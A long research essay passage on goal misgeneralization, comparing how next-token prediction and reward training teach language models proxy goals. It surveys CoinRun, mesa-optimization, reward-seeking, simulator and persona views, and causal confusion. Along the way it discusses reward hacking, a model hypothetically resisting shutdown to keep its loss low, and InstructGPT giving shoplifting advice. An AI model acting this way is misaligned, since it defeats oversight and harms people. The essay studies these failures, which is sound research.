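The same team tried a similar idea with summaries, with less success. They reasoned that a language model that summarizes news articles might learn that a summary should state facts about the world, and might then make up facts when it summarizes an essay that contains none. One of them later recalled that the model sometimes invented facts, but that most of its behaviour was just strange, and they could not describe it as competent pursuit of the wrong goal. They left this test out of the paper, along with others that had not worked well enough.

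This failed attempt limits what one can conclude from Gopher. The published case was the best of several ideas, so it is weak evidence of how often prompts produce a clean proxy. The summaries also suggest that a language model in an unfamiliar situation can stay fluent without doing anything that a simple goal would explain. That outcome fits neither "goal misgeneralization" nor "capability failure" very well, and researchers seldom had to deal with it in the game agents.

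### A possible case in InstructGPT

Shah and colleagues' other language-model example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked both models how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with more questions, including how to get out of paying for a car. InstructGPT answered with a long paragraph of practical advice.

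Shah and colleagues conjecture that InstructGPT's training contained few harmful questions. Its designers wanted it to give informative answers only to harmless questions, but it could have learned to give them to all questions, because both goals lead to the same responses when the questions are harmless.

They list this as only a possible example, because the feedback may have been wrong. OpenAI had told the raters who judged the responses to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. If the raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, InstructGPT did what its training rewarded. One of its developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not.

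Shah and colleagues borrow a distinction from earlier work between what designers want, the blueprint they make from it (the reward or labels they actually train on), and how the trained system behaves. Reward hacking comes from a gap between the designers' wishes and the blueprint, and goal misgeneralization comes from a gap between the blueprint and the behaviour. InstructGPT's blueprint may not have been consistent about harmful questions, in which case it isn't clear which gap produced the advice. It would help to know how the judges would have rated a polite refusal to the same question, but this will often be hard to find out for assistants trained on large amounts of feedback from many people.

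### A search process inside the network

So far we have described "the model" as the thing that has the goal. That was natural for CoinRun, even though the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. With a language model, there is more than one candidate for what has the goal.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between a success metric, the standard by which training evaluates a system, and a target state, which the system itself acts to bring about. For a language model, low loss is a success metric. Once training has stopped, that metric no longer changes the network, and any target states it has must already be part of it.

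One kind of goal a language model could have is the objective of a search process within the network. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimization in 2019 for when a trained model runs its own search algorithm with an explicitly represented objective. That objective might differ from the training objective. On texts unlike its training data, such a model should keep pursuing the same objective and find new means when the old ones fail.

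There is an argument that training on next-token prediction could produce a model with a goal. A predictor has limited computation for each token, so it has to select which parts of a long text to work on and which results to keep for later. A network that searched for the best selection by working out the consequences of each option might predict better than one that relied on fixed rules, and training would then favour it. This search might later extend from the network's own calculations to the text it produces, or to the people who read it.

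Nothing obvious in pretraining would encourage that last step. The model's predictions don't change its training text, so making a worse prediction now never improves its results later. If anything, training would remove a slight tendency to pursue distant aims, because it would interfere with the current prediction. The best counterargument is that pretraining does reward one kind of foresight. The network's calculations at one position remain available at later positions, so it helps to work out early what will be needed later. An objective could also arise as a by-product of some other useful process. These are reasons not to rule out a learned search process, but they aren't evidence that any language model contains one.

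The experiments with game agents don't provide that evidence. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization, and both groups note that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

A search process could cause trouble even with the correct objective. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a prediction system that makes self-fulfilling prophecies. If a system's only objective were to forecast accurately, and people acted on its forecasts, it could predict that a bank would collapse and be right because the forecast made customers panic. This would not be goal misgeneralization, because the system's objective would match its training objective exactly.

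### A predictor with no stake in its loss

Perhaps the network predicts text well without having prediction as a goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner makes the equivalent argument about reinforcement learning. He argues that a reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it, so an agent trained with rewards won't necessarily come to want reward, though many people assume it will.

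His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash and cans at the time, so the button strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and put it away. Later the robot becomes sophisticated enough to understand that the button changes its behaviour. It could now press the button itself, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of the button. Pressing it might even make the robot worse at clearing up trash.

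Turner also considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. The coin agents illustrate this, since they pursued neither the reward nor the coin.

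He extends the idea to losses in a single remark, saying that a loss signal also just reshapes the system. This can be tested in a text predictor, since only a model with the goal of a low loss would have reason, for the sake of that loss, to steer conversations towards predictable text, improve its own predictions, or prevent anyone from switching it off. Under distribution shift, a model without that goal would keep applying the patterns it had learned, and whether its behaviour looked purposeful would depend on which patterns the new text triggered.

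Other people dispute the claim about reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. Critics also cite reward hacking by recent language models as evidence that these models pursue reward, but a model can hack its reward without seeking it, as the simulated claw showed.

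Turner's own account leads to a more serious difficulty. He thinks an agent would most directly come to value reward if it already made decisions with reward in mind, so that training strengthened those thoughts. A robot that starts from random weights has no such thoughts, but a pretrained language model has processed many passages about students who study for the grade and employees who work for the bonus, and it can readily produce more. Turner writes that he had not tried to analyse reinforcement learning on pretrained language models, and he later added that the essay concerns only certain kinds of algorithm, including proximal policy optimization. His argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a base model has low loss as a goal, but weaker reason to doubt that a reward-trained assistant could become reward-seeking.

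### The characters in the text

A language model can write a dialogue in which a burglar tries to open a safe and a detective tries to stop him. Their goals conflict, so the network can't have both. Since 2022 some alignment researchers have described such a network as a simulator. They compare it to the laws of physics, which have no goals themselves but govern animals that want food. The network contains general rules about how text continues. Characters with goals appear in the text when those rules make them likely, and can disappear when the scene changes.

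This view is compatible with the previous one, because the network may have no goal of its own while the burglar it writes about has a clear one and pursues it skilfully for several pages. This view also explains why a better predictor need not be a more effective agent. A model that predicts people accurately has to reproduce their mistakes and changes of mind, and it can write a terrible chess player even if it can also write an excellent one.

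In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, apply the idea to finished assistants. They propose that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story, and the network is like the story's author or an actor playing the part. The researchers also mention that assistants often seem frustrated when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to.

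If Marks and colleagues are right, an assistant in an unfamiliar situation will do what the character it plays would do there. The effect of a training example would then depend on what it implies about the kind of person who would respond that way. They therefore recommend reasoning about assistants in human terms and adding admirable AI characters to the training data.

In this account, the character may be too vague to predict anything. *LLMs roleplay characters* argues that the large laboratories, apart from Anthropic, have made almost no effort to give their assistant a coherent personality. They specified that it should be cheerful, helpful, truthful and never embarrassing to the company, and left the base model to infer what kind of person behaves like that. If so, almost any behaviour could be attributed to some character after the fact. A defender can answer that this is a problem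 with a particular assistant and not with the theory, and that one can describe the character before the test and then check whether it predicts more than a simple rule would, though the theory is useful only if someone does this.

Another objection is that an actor is also a person with reasons for taking the part, so there might be something behind the characters that has aims of its own, such as performing well. Supporters of the simulator view reply that the behaviour of base models doesn't require this assumption, just as physics produces creatures without anybody playing them. That reply is reasonable for base models but weaker for an assistant after long reward training, because the training rewards the network's own outputs and gives it a single part to play.

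### One proxy, three predictions

These views would matter little if they all predicted the same behaviour. Take again the assistant that learned to refuse requests with swear words in them. All three views can explain why it won't help someone who swears about a blocked drain. The views differ about two other cases. In one, a user asks the model to write a play in which a customer swears at a plumber and asks for help with a drain. In the other, a user asks the assistant to explain a harmless but crude joke that contains no swear words. No one seems to have published predictions for these cases, but they follow fairly directly:

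| What has the goal | The plumber in the play | The crude joke |
|---|---|---|
| A search process that aims to leave swearing unanswered | The plumber refuses too, or the plot prevents the repair | The assistant explains it |
| Nothing: the network learned a pattern that links swearing to refusal | Depends on how closely the play resembles the training examples | The assistant explains it |
| The Assistant, whom the network now writes as a prudish person | The plumber helps, since the plumber is a different character | The assistant declines, or explains it with some disapproval |

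The second row is the least definite, because "resembles" could mean many things. If the plumber helped, that would be evidence against the search process but not against the other two views. If the assistant objected to the joke, that would be evidence for the prudish character, unless its refusals had already been spreading to all sorts of requests, since a general tendency to refuse would produce the same objection.

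Tests for a proxy goal in a language model should cover more than one role. Langosco and colleagues could find the coin agents' proxy by moving the coin, because an agent in CoinRun has only one role. In a language model, a proxy that appears in the assistant's replies may disappear when the same network writes another speaker's lines. An experimenter who tests only one role could conclude that the model has the wrong goal or that it has none, depending on which role they test.

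## Which differences between the two kinds of training matter?

The coin agents could ignore the coin because doing so did not reduce their reward in training. Next-token prediction differs from their training in at least six ways that affect how much relying on a proxy would raise a language model's loss, or how easily the model would learn one. Some of these differences make learning a proxy less likely, and others make it more likely.

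### An answer at every token

In reward training, a whole response shares one score. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give the formula for a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each response an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

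A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight responses, and the two correct ones earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct responses more probable, including those in sentences that had nothing to do with the right answer. If all eight responses are correct, every advantage is zero, so a model that earns full reward by following a proxy gets no signal that anything is wrong.

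Next-token prediction compares the model's prediction with the text at every position, so it can penalize the exact token where a proxy produces a wrong prediction. It also doesn't require the model to generate the right token first. Suppose that, on a separating example, the model gives the right token a probability p of 0.01. Next-token training raises that token's score (the number the network turns into a probability) in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.99. The simplest form of reward training, with a reward of 1 for the right token and 0 for any other, raises it in proportion to p(1 − p) on average, or about 0.0099. This is a hundred times weaker because the model rarely samples the right token. Even with eight attempts, the chance of sampling it at least once is less than 8 percent.

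Next-token prediction gives the model a correct answer at every token, which makes it less likely than reinforcement learning to teach a proxy, provided that the text contains examples where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different answers. Without such examples, the proxy fits every correct answer, so training reinforces it.

### What a proxy costs

A short calculation shows how large the penalty is. Call a token a decision if it commits the model to one behaviour or another, like the first word of a refusal. Suppose that 2 percent of decisions are separating examples, the share of random coins that was enough in CoinRun, and that a model which follows the proxy gives the right token a probability of 0.01 in those cases. Each of them costs ln 100, or 4.61 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Averaged over all decisions, the extra loss is

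0.02 × ln 100 = 0.092 nats per decision

An agent whose total reward runs from 0 to 1 loses at most 0.02 on average by following the same proxy. This penalty can't be compared in size with the language model's extra loss, because reward and nats are different units. But only the agent's penalty has an upper limit. If the language model put more probability on the proxy's answer and only 0.0001 on the right token, its extra loss would double to 0.184 nats, while the agent would still lose at most 0.02.

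The model can't avoid this penalty by hedging. If it gave the intended answer a probability of 2 percent wherever the proxy pointed elsewhere, it would match the overall frequencies, but its loss would still be 0.098 nats per decision. At 1 percent, the loss would be 0.102, including the small loss from withholding that 1 percent in ordinary cases. To bring its loss close to zero, the model has to tell the two kinds of case apart.

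However, most tokens in a text are not decisions, and training averages the loss over all of them:

| Share of tokens that are decisions | Extra loss per token (nats) | Share of a total loss of 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.092 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0092 | 0.46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000092 | 0.0046% |

In the last row, a developer who watched only the average loss would never notice the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a proxy can survive when training stops slightly short of the best possible average, and in this row the shortfall would be one ten-thousandth of a nat. Reward training doesn't dilute the proxy's effect in this way, because words that don't affect the score don't count towards it.

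The correction can be strong even when the average is small. The update at each separating token is full size, and updates from unrelated text cancel it only if they compete for the same weights. The number of separating tokens therefore matters more than their share. At the rates in the last row, a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the most that Olmo 3 used in pretraining, would contain 118 million separating examples, while a fine-tuning set of a million tokens would contain 20. By this estimate, a proxy is much less likely to survive pretraining than to survive a small round of fine-tuning.

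In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticize the steepness of the logarithm. They argue that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) amounts to reinforcement learning with a badly designed implicit reward. Multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token improved their results on several difficult benchmarks. It would also make the correction in our example a hundred times smaller, because the right token has a probability of only 0.01. A change that keeps a model from fitting odd tokens in its examples might also keep it from unlearning a proxy that only a few examples contradict.

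### Text that does not react

Existing text contains correct answers only for the situations its writers encountered, but a language model that acts will encounter others. Researchers had already encountered this problem in imitation learning, in which a network learns to act by predicting what an expert did. Next-token training on a record of someone's actions is imitation learning.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict most of the braking from that light, and has little need to look for pedestrians. On the road, the network is the driver. The light stays off until it brakes, and it doesn't brake until the light comes on. An identical network that can't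 see the dashboard has to attend to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

The researchers reproduced the effect in standard test games by adding the player's previous action to the input. In Pong, for instance, they printed a symbol for that action on the screen. The network with the symbol predicted held-out recordings of the expert more accurately but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment on driving in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes repeating the last action as a widespread form of the problem.

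*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) characterizes causal confusion by two symptoms, a low loss on the recordings and poor performance in use. Testing the model on more recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the brake light predicts braking in those too. To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then chose between the subsets either by letting the network act and measuring its reward, or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods need information that the recordings don't contain.

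Fixed text therefore makes this kind of proxy more likely. A reinforcement-learning driver that waited for the brake light would hit things during training and lose reward. But an agent's own experience corrects a proxy only if its behaviour leads to situations where the proxy and the goal differ. The CoinRun agent could not move the coin, so it still had the proxy after 200 million steps of experience.

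It is also doubtful whether causal confusion gives a network a wrong goal. A car that never brakes isn't skilfully pursuing a goal, so its failure looks more like one of capability, even though it has the same origin as the coin agents' proxy.

### When a model treats its own output as evidence

A second failure of imitation occurs when the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with five slot machines. One machine pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model that has learned to predict the expert perfectly then plays in the expert's place, without knowing which machine is best.

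Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. It began with a belief of 20 percent that machine 3 was the best. If it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, the choice is strong evidence for machine 3:

- If machine 3 is the best, the expert plays it and loses with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.
- If some other machine is the best, the expert plays machine 3 and loses with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075.

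The belief in machine 3 then rises from 20 to 33 percent, although the model has just lost. If the model learned only from the outcome, the belief would fall to about 8 percent. In one simulated run, the model that treated its own choices as evidence played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. The version that learned only from outcomes found machine 1 in all three runs the researchers show.

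The equivalent in language is information that the writer had but the text doesn't show. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author, because people who named an author in the training data usually knew who it was. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the prediction is correct for text that people wrote. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when the rest of the text reveals most of what the writer knew.

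Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in an experiment where a language model received a word each turn, looked up its number in a list, and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors these turns contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the researchers scored each turn's update separately from the total it started from. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) relates this result to its own, easier task, in which models kept a counter that only went up by one and the count stayed correct.

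Neither effect requires a proxy goal, but either could be mistaken for one. A model that defends a false claim for ten turns can seem to want the reader to believe it, but it may only be continuing from its first guess. Tests for goals should therefore use many separate conversations, because replies within one conversation are not independent observations.

Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes the problem of mistaken evidence. Reward training does something similar, so this failure should be most common in base models and in models fine-tuned only on other people's text.

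### Matching a mixture or finding a winner

If nine in ten writers follow a proxy and the other follows the intended goal, the best predictor gives the proxy behaviour a probability of 90 percent and the intended behaviour 10 percent. Reinforcement learning with a correct reward instead moves probability towards the intended behaviour wherever the two differ, until the proxy behaviour has almost none left.

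Douglas and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of training with a small card game. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The best opening is therefore a diamond, but a model trained on games by random players and then asked for a winning game opens with a diamond only a third of the time. Most random players who open with a diamond pick a heart later and lose. The model chooses its opening as if it would make the same mistake, although after a diamond it would play two more.

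If we retrain the model on its own games and ask for a winning game again, the share of diamond openings rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds and four fifths with further rounds. The model wins two thirds of its games at first and nine tenths after the third retraining. By then it has stopped hedging against other players' mistakes. A commenter on a post by Gwern made the general point informally that a model fitted to existing data is less goal-directed than one reinforced on its own samples, because the first mostly learns to cover all the possibilities.

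When the proxy and the intended goal earn the same reward, reward training favors neither. Hou and colleagues define the objective as the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute their probability. The distribution that maximizes this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Two responses with the same reward therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model.

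Suppose a model starts with a 30 percent chance of reaching the right answer by relying on a proxy, a 10 percent chance of reaching it by the intended reasoning, and a 60 percent chance of giving a wrong answer. If the penalty is small, training removes almost all the wrong answers, and the model then relies on the proxy in about 75 percent of its responses and on the intended reasoning in about 25 percent. The proxy is still three times as likely as the intended reasoning, but the model uses it much more often than before training.

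The same bias can appear without an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that when a new task has many solutions, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards those closest to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) cites similar findings. An assistant's proxies after reward training may therefore depend heavily on the ones it had before.

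This difference doesn't favour either method overall. A model trained on next-token prediction keeps a proxy about as often as the data contain it. Reward training can eliminate the proxy if training examples expose it by separating it from the intended goal, and can make it dominant if they don't.

### Credit for what happens later

The agents in the chest game went after useless keys because keys had led to chests in training. Reinforcement learning assigns credit for a reward to the actions that came before it, so a useful means can acquire value of its own. Next-token prediction doesn't credit a word for what follows it, so it is less likely to teach a model to value a means for its own sake.

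A network can do some preparation for later words. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compares two explanations of why a network's calculations at one word help with later words. Under "pre-caching", the network calculates something now because it will be needed later, even if this doesn't help with the current word. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the current word happens to help later as well. A network trained on artificial data did learn pre-caching. With ordinary text, breadcrumbs explained more, particularly in small models, but pre-caching mattered more as models got larger. Even pre-caching only helps the network predict later text, not influence it. A predictor can still reproduce misplaced aims when it writes a character who has them, such as a miser.

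### A large library and one game

A large body of text, unlike CoinRun, has coins in many places, such as pockets and fountains, so no simple rule about their position would fit. Such variety makes a model less likely to learn most simple proxies, as long as it breaks the relevant coincidence. Rare subjects are an exception. A subject that takes up one token in a billion would have only 5,900 tokens in a corpus of 5.9 trillion, about the length of a long magazine article, and the same coincidence could easily be present throughout.

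Text also contains accounts of what people tried and why it worked. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what a network can learn about cause and effect by imitation alone. They trained an agent on records of an expert playing games with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every game. The expert first changed each variable to see what happened, then used the results to maximize one chosen variable. D never influenced E in the training records, but it did in the tests. The agent had to discover this link and use it, and it earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules such as repeating whichever action had worked best so far.

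A second experiment is more directly relevant to proxies. The agent had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. In training, the right object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so no example separated the three features. But the agent also learned to predict short explanations of why a choice was right. When the features later pointed to different objects, the agent chose by the feature the explanations had mentioned, whether shape or texture. The coin agents never received a sentence that mentioned the coin.

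The researchers then gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text, four worked examples of a similar task. In every example, the relevant feature was one of the same two, such as colour or shape. The model could also solve cases in which the third feature mattered, but only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

These results weaken the argument that a passive learner can only pick up correlations, but they don't rule out causal confusion. The expert's records contained experiments, the agent could experiment during the test, and the causal systems were small. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies. Explanations can also mislead, since the agents followed whichever feature the explanations named. If people in a corpus routinely give the wrong reason for a right choice, a model could learn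 the proxy more effectively than it would from examples alone.

### Starting with the concept of a coin

The coin agents started from random weights, so they had to learn to recognize a coin from the same rewards that were meant to teach them to pursue it. They could learn to move right much sooner. A pretrained language model already distinguishes coins from walls and harmful requests from rude ones, so the intended goal is not necessarily harder to learn than a proxy. But the model also has concepts for many proxies that a coin agent could never have formed, such as pleasing the reader or satisfying a grader (reward-seeking). Pretraining therefore changes which proxies are easy to learn, and could make a model more or less likely to learn one, depending on the task.

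Some evidence suggests that prior knowledge affects what a model learns from its examples. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several base models on written-out reasoning from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. A model with 14 billion weights improved from 77.8 to 91.5 percent on a mathematics test and from 44.1 to 53.0 percent on graduate-level science questions. It had apparently learned general habits such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. Weaker models, which had less relevant knowledge, gained much less and tended to copy the length of the reasoning, which is a fair example of a proxy for careful thought.

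### One model, two kinds of training

Langosco and colleagues' agents differ from language models in all of these ways at once. To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers can take copies of one pretrained model, train some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, and compare them on tasks that differ from those in training.

The best-known comparison is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, a model with 11 billion weights had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt stated the rule each time. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The figures below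 are for the versions that used text only:

| Task under the new rule | Before the training compared | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards (problems solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model perform worse under the new rules, and reward training made it perform better. However, the researchers changed more than the training method. Their reward training started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which it needed to produce answers in a usable format. Reward training also let the model revise an answer after reading comments from a checking program.

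Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, asked what the fine-tuned models were doing when they failed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the Sokoban training examples, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt told the model to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. The researchers also built a fake version of this test, which gave the same instruction but accepted only the old words. A model could succeed there only by ignoring the instruction and solving the puzzle with the old commands. The results for a model with 7 billion weights, as shares of puzzles solved, were:

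| Training | Old commands | Numbered commands | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 |
| The same, with varied command names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| The same, with varied command names | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Reward training after brief fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0 |

The first row closely resembles the coin agents' failure. The model still solved the puzzle skilfully, but it followed a rule that had always worked in training, "answer with these four words", and ignored the instruction that should have determined the words. The feedback was correct, this proxy predicted what the model did, and varied examples removed the failure. Early in training, the model had often obeyed the new instructions, but it later lost that habit. The proxy is as clear as "move right", though one may hesitate to call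 a choice of words a goal. The failure didn't appear everywhere. In the card game, a second model solved 68 percent of the fake problems after fine-tuning on answers, while the 7-billion-weight model solved only 1 percent.

The table also suggests that reward training deserves less credit than the title of Chu and colleagues' paper implies. Lin and colleagues' reward-trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the fairest comparison is with a model fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. The fine-tuned model did better on numbered commands (0.80 against 0.69) and worse when the commands were arbitrary symbols (0.22 against 0.55). But the written-out reasoning came from a different model that had already been reward-trained on the same task, so the fine-tuned models were learning partly from the results of reward training.

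Other critics attribute the gap to unequal conditions. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on about 20,000 mathematics examples. After one pass, it had improved at mathematics but gained little or got worse elsewhere, which is the usual finding. After eight passes, it outperformed the base model on programming, science and instruction-following, so someone who tested it early would have concluded that it didn't generalize. It also became more willing to answer harmful requests, and its reasoning sometimes justified doing so with phrases such as "for educational purposes". The training that improved its general skills had therefore also changed behaviour that none of the mathematics examples directly taught.

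Hou and colleagues examined the effect of the amount of training data. Reward training typically generates eight responses per problem, whereas the fine-tuned models in earlier comparisons were trained on one. With a single correct response per problem, their fine-tuned models did worse than the reward-trained one on general reasoning. When they matched the total at about 138,000 responses, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers, supervised fine-tuning did as well as reward training. Fine-tuning on a mixture of responses from two models did even better. The larger sets contained more of the unusual solution methods, and the researchers think these explain much of the improvement. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the training data, for models that handle images, and tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

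Hou and colleagues took 90 percent of their best mixture from a copy of the model that had already had reward training. Their result shows that next-token updates can teach what reward updates teach, given the right examples, but not that one can find those examples without letting a model try things and scoring the results.

Most of these comparisons measure how often a model is right, and a wrong answer doesn't show which rule the model followed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing this by building a misleading feature into the training data. On one instruction-following task where 90 percent of the data had the feature, accuracy was 33 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 37 percent after direct preference optimization (DPO), and 40 percent after KTO, a related method that uses separate good and bad responses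 instead of pairs. These differences are small, and neither DPO nor KTO is reward training on the model's own outputs. Among these comparisons, the fake Sokoban test gives the clearest evidence about proxies, and the larger effect there came from varying the examples. With answers alone, varying them raised success on numbered commands from 0 to 0.89 without any change to the training method.

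## Do models trained only to predict the next token learn proxies?

Models trained only to predict the next token do learn proxies, if a proxy can be any feature that predicts the training text well but fails elsewhere. But no study seems to have shown a base model skilfully pursuing a wrong goal unless a prompt led it to do so. Researchers have mostly found models that either apply the wrong rule to a fixed task, such as moving the wrong word when turning a statement into a question, or can't do the task at all, which is a capability failure.

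Much of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial text. Researchers know which coincidences the training text contains when they write it themselves, but not when it is several trillion tokens from the web.

### A shortcut through the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built an easy puzzle that ordinary next-token training fails to teach models to solve. The puzzle is a star-shaped map in which several separate paths lead outward from a central start, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The prompt lists every link in random order, then gives the start and the goal. The model has to write out the path between them.

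Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 61, and the links are 20→61, 7→12, 88→20, 45→3, 7→88 and 12→45. The answer is 7, 88, 20, 61. Only the step from 7 requires planning, because 7 leads to both 12 and 88. The simplest method is to work backwards from 61. The link to 61 comes from 20, and the link to 20 comes from 88, so the first step must be 88.

Next-token training lets the model avoid this work. When it predicts the third number, its input already contains the correct second number, 88, so it can find the link that starts with 88 and copy the other end. It can find 61 from 20 in the same way, and neither prediction depends on the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

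The shortcut also makes the first step harder to learn. Without it, the model would have to find 20 and 88 by working backwards, and each success would help with the next. Once the model can predict the later numbers by copying, they add almost nothing to the loss, and only the first step is left to learn from. That step requires combining several lookups, and if one is wrong, the result is usually no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward a nearly correct procedure. With ten possible operations at each of four stages, there would be 10,000 combinations to search.

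The researchers trained networks on 200,000 maps and tested them on new maps of exactly the same shape. The results below are for GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained model, on paths of five numbers:

| Paths from the start | Correct path | Follows a randomly chosen first step to the end | Correct path, trained on reversed answers | Correct path, trained with the answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
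| 2 | 48.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.8% |

The second column shows the score expected from picking a path at random. Two smaller networks trained from scratch did about as badly, so pretraining wasn't the cause. All the models had learned to reproduce the training answers, so they must have memorized the first steps of those answers, which didn't help on a new map. For the third column, the researchers chose the first step, and the model followed the path from there accurately even when it led away from the goal.

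Reversing the answer solves the problem because there is only one way back from the goal. The researchers also tried hiding the answer during training, replacing its earlier numbers with blanks so that the model had nothing to copy. This was less reliable, failing completely on two paths of 20 numbers and rarely working for networks trained from scratch. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes this inconsistency, but treats the partial success as evidence that the visible answer causes the problem.

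GPT-2 Large still performed no better than chance when it was trained on the first step alone, with no later numbers to copy, which supports the explanation. Even without the shortcut, the model couldn't learn the first step from examples of that step alone. The shortcut therefore matters because it keeps the model from learning the easier intermediate steps, which would have made the first step learnable.

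In the star puzzle, the error comes at the first step. This differs from the way small mistakes accumulate in a long text, where a model with a 1 percent chance of error at each token has a more than 86 percent chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. When given the correct first step in the puzzle, a small network made few mistakes even on paths of 40 numbers.

A model that competently follows the wrong path looks a little like the coin agents, but this is a capability failure, because the model can't find the right path even on maps like those it trained on. The failure is still relevant to proxies because of how it arises. Training on the correct answer at every token usually helps to expose a proxy, but here it creates one. Each correct token hints at the next, so the model can get every token except the first right by following the path it is already on.

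It isn't clear how often this happens in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they suggest some could solve the puzzle if their pretraining had included similar problems worked out step by step. They conjecture that a model trained on novels might learn to explain a plot twist from earlier events without learning to plan one. Their closest evidence is that a small network learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when they hid the answer or reversed its digits.

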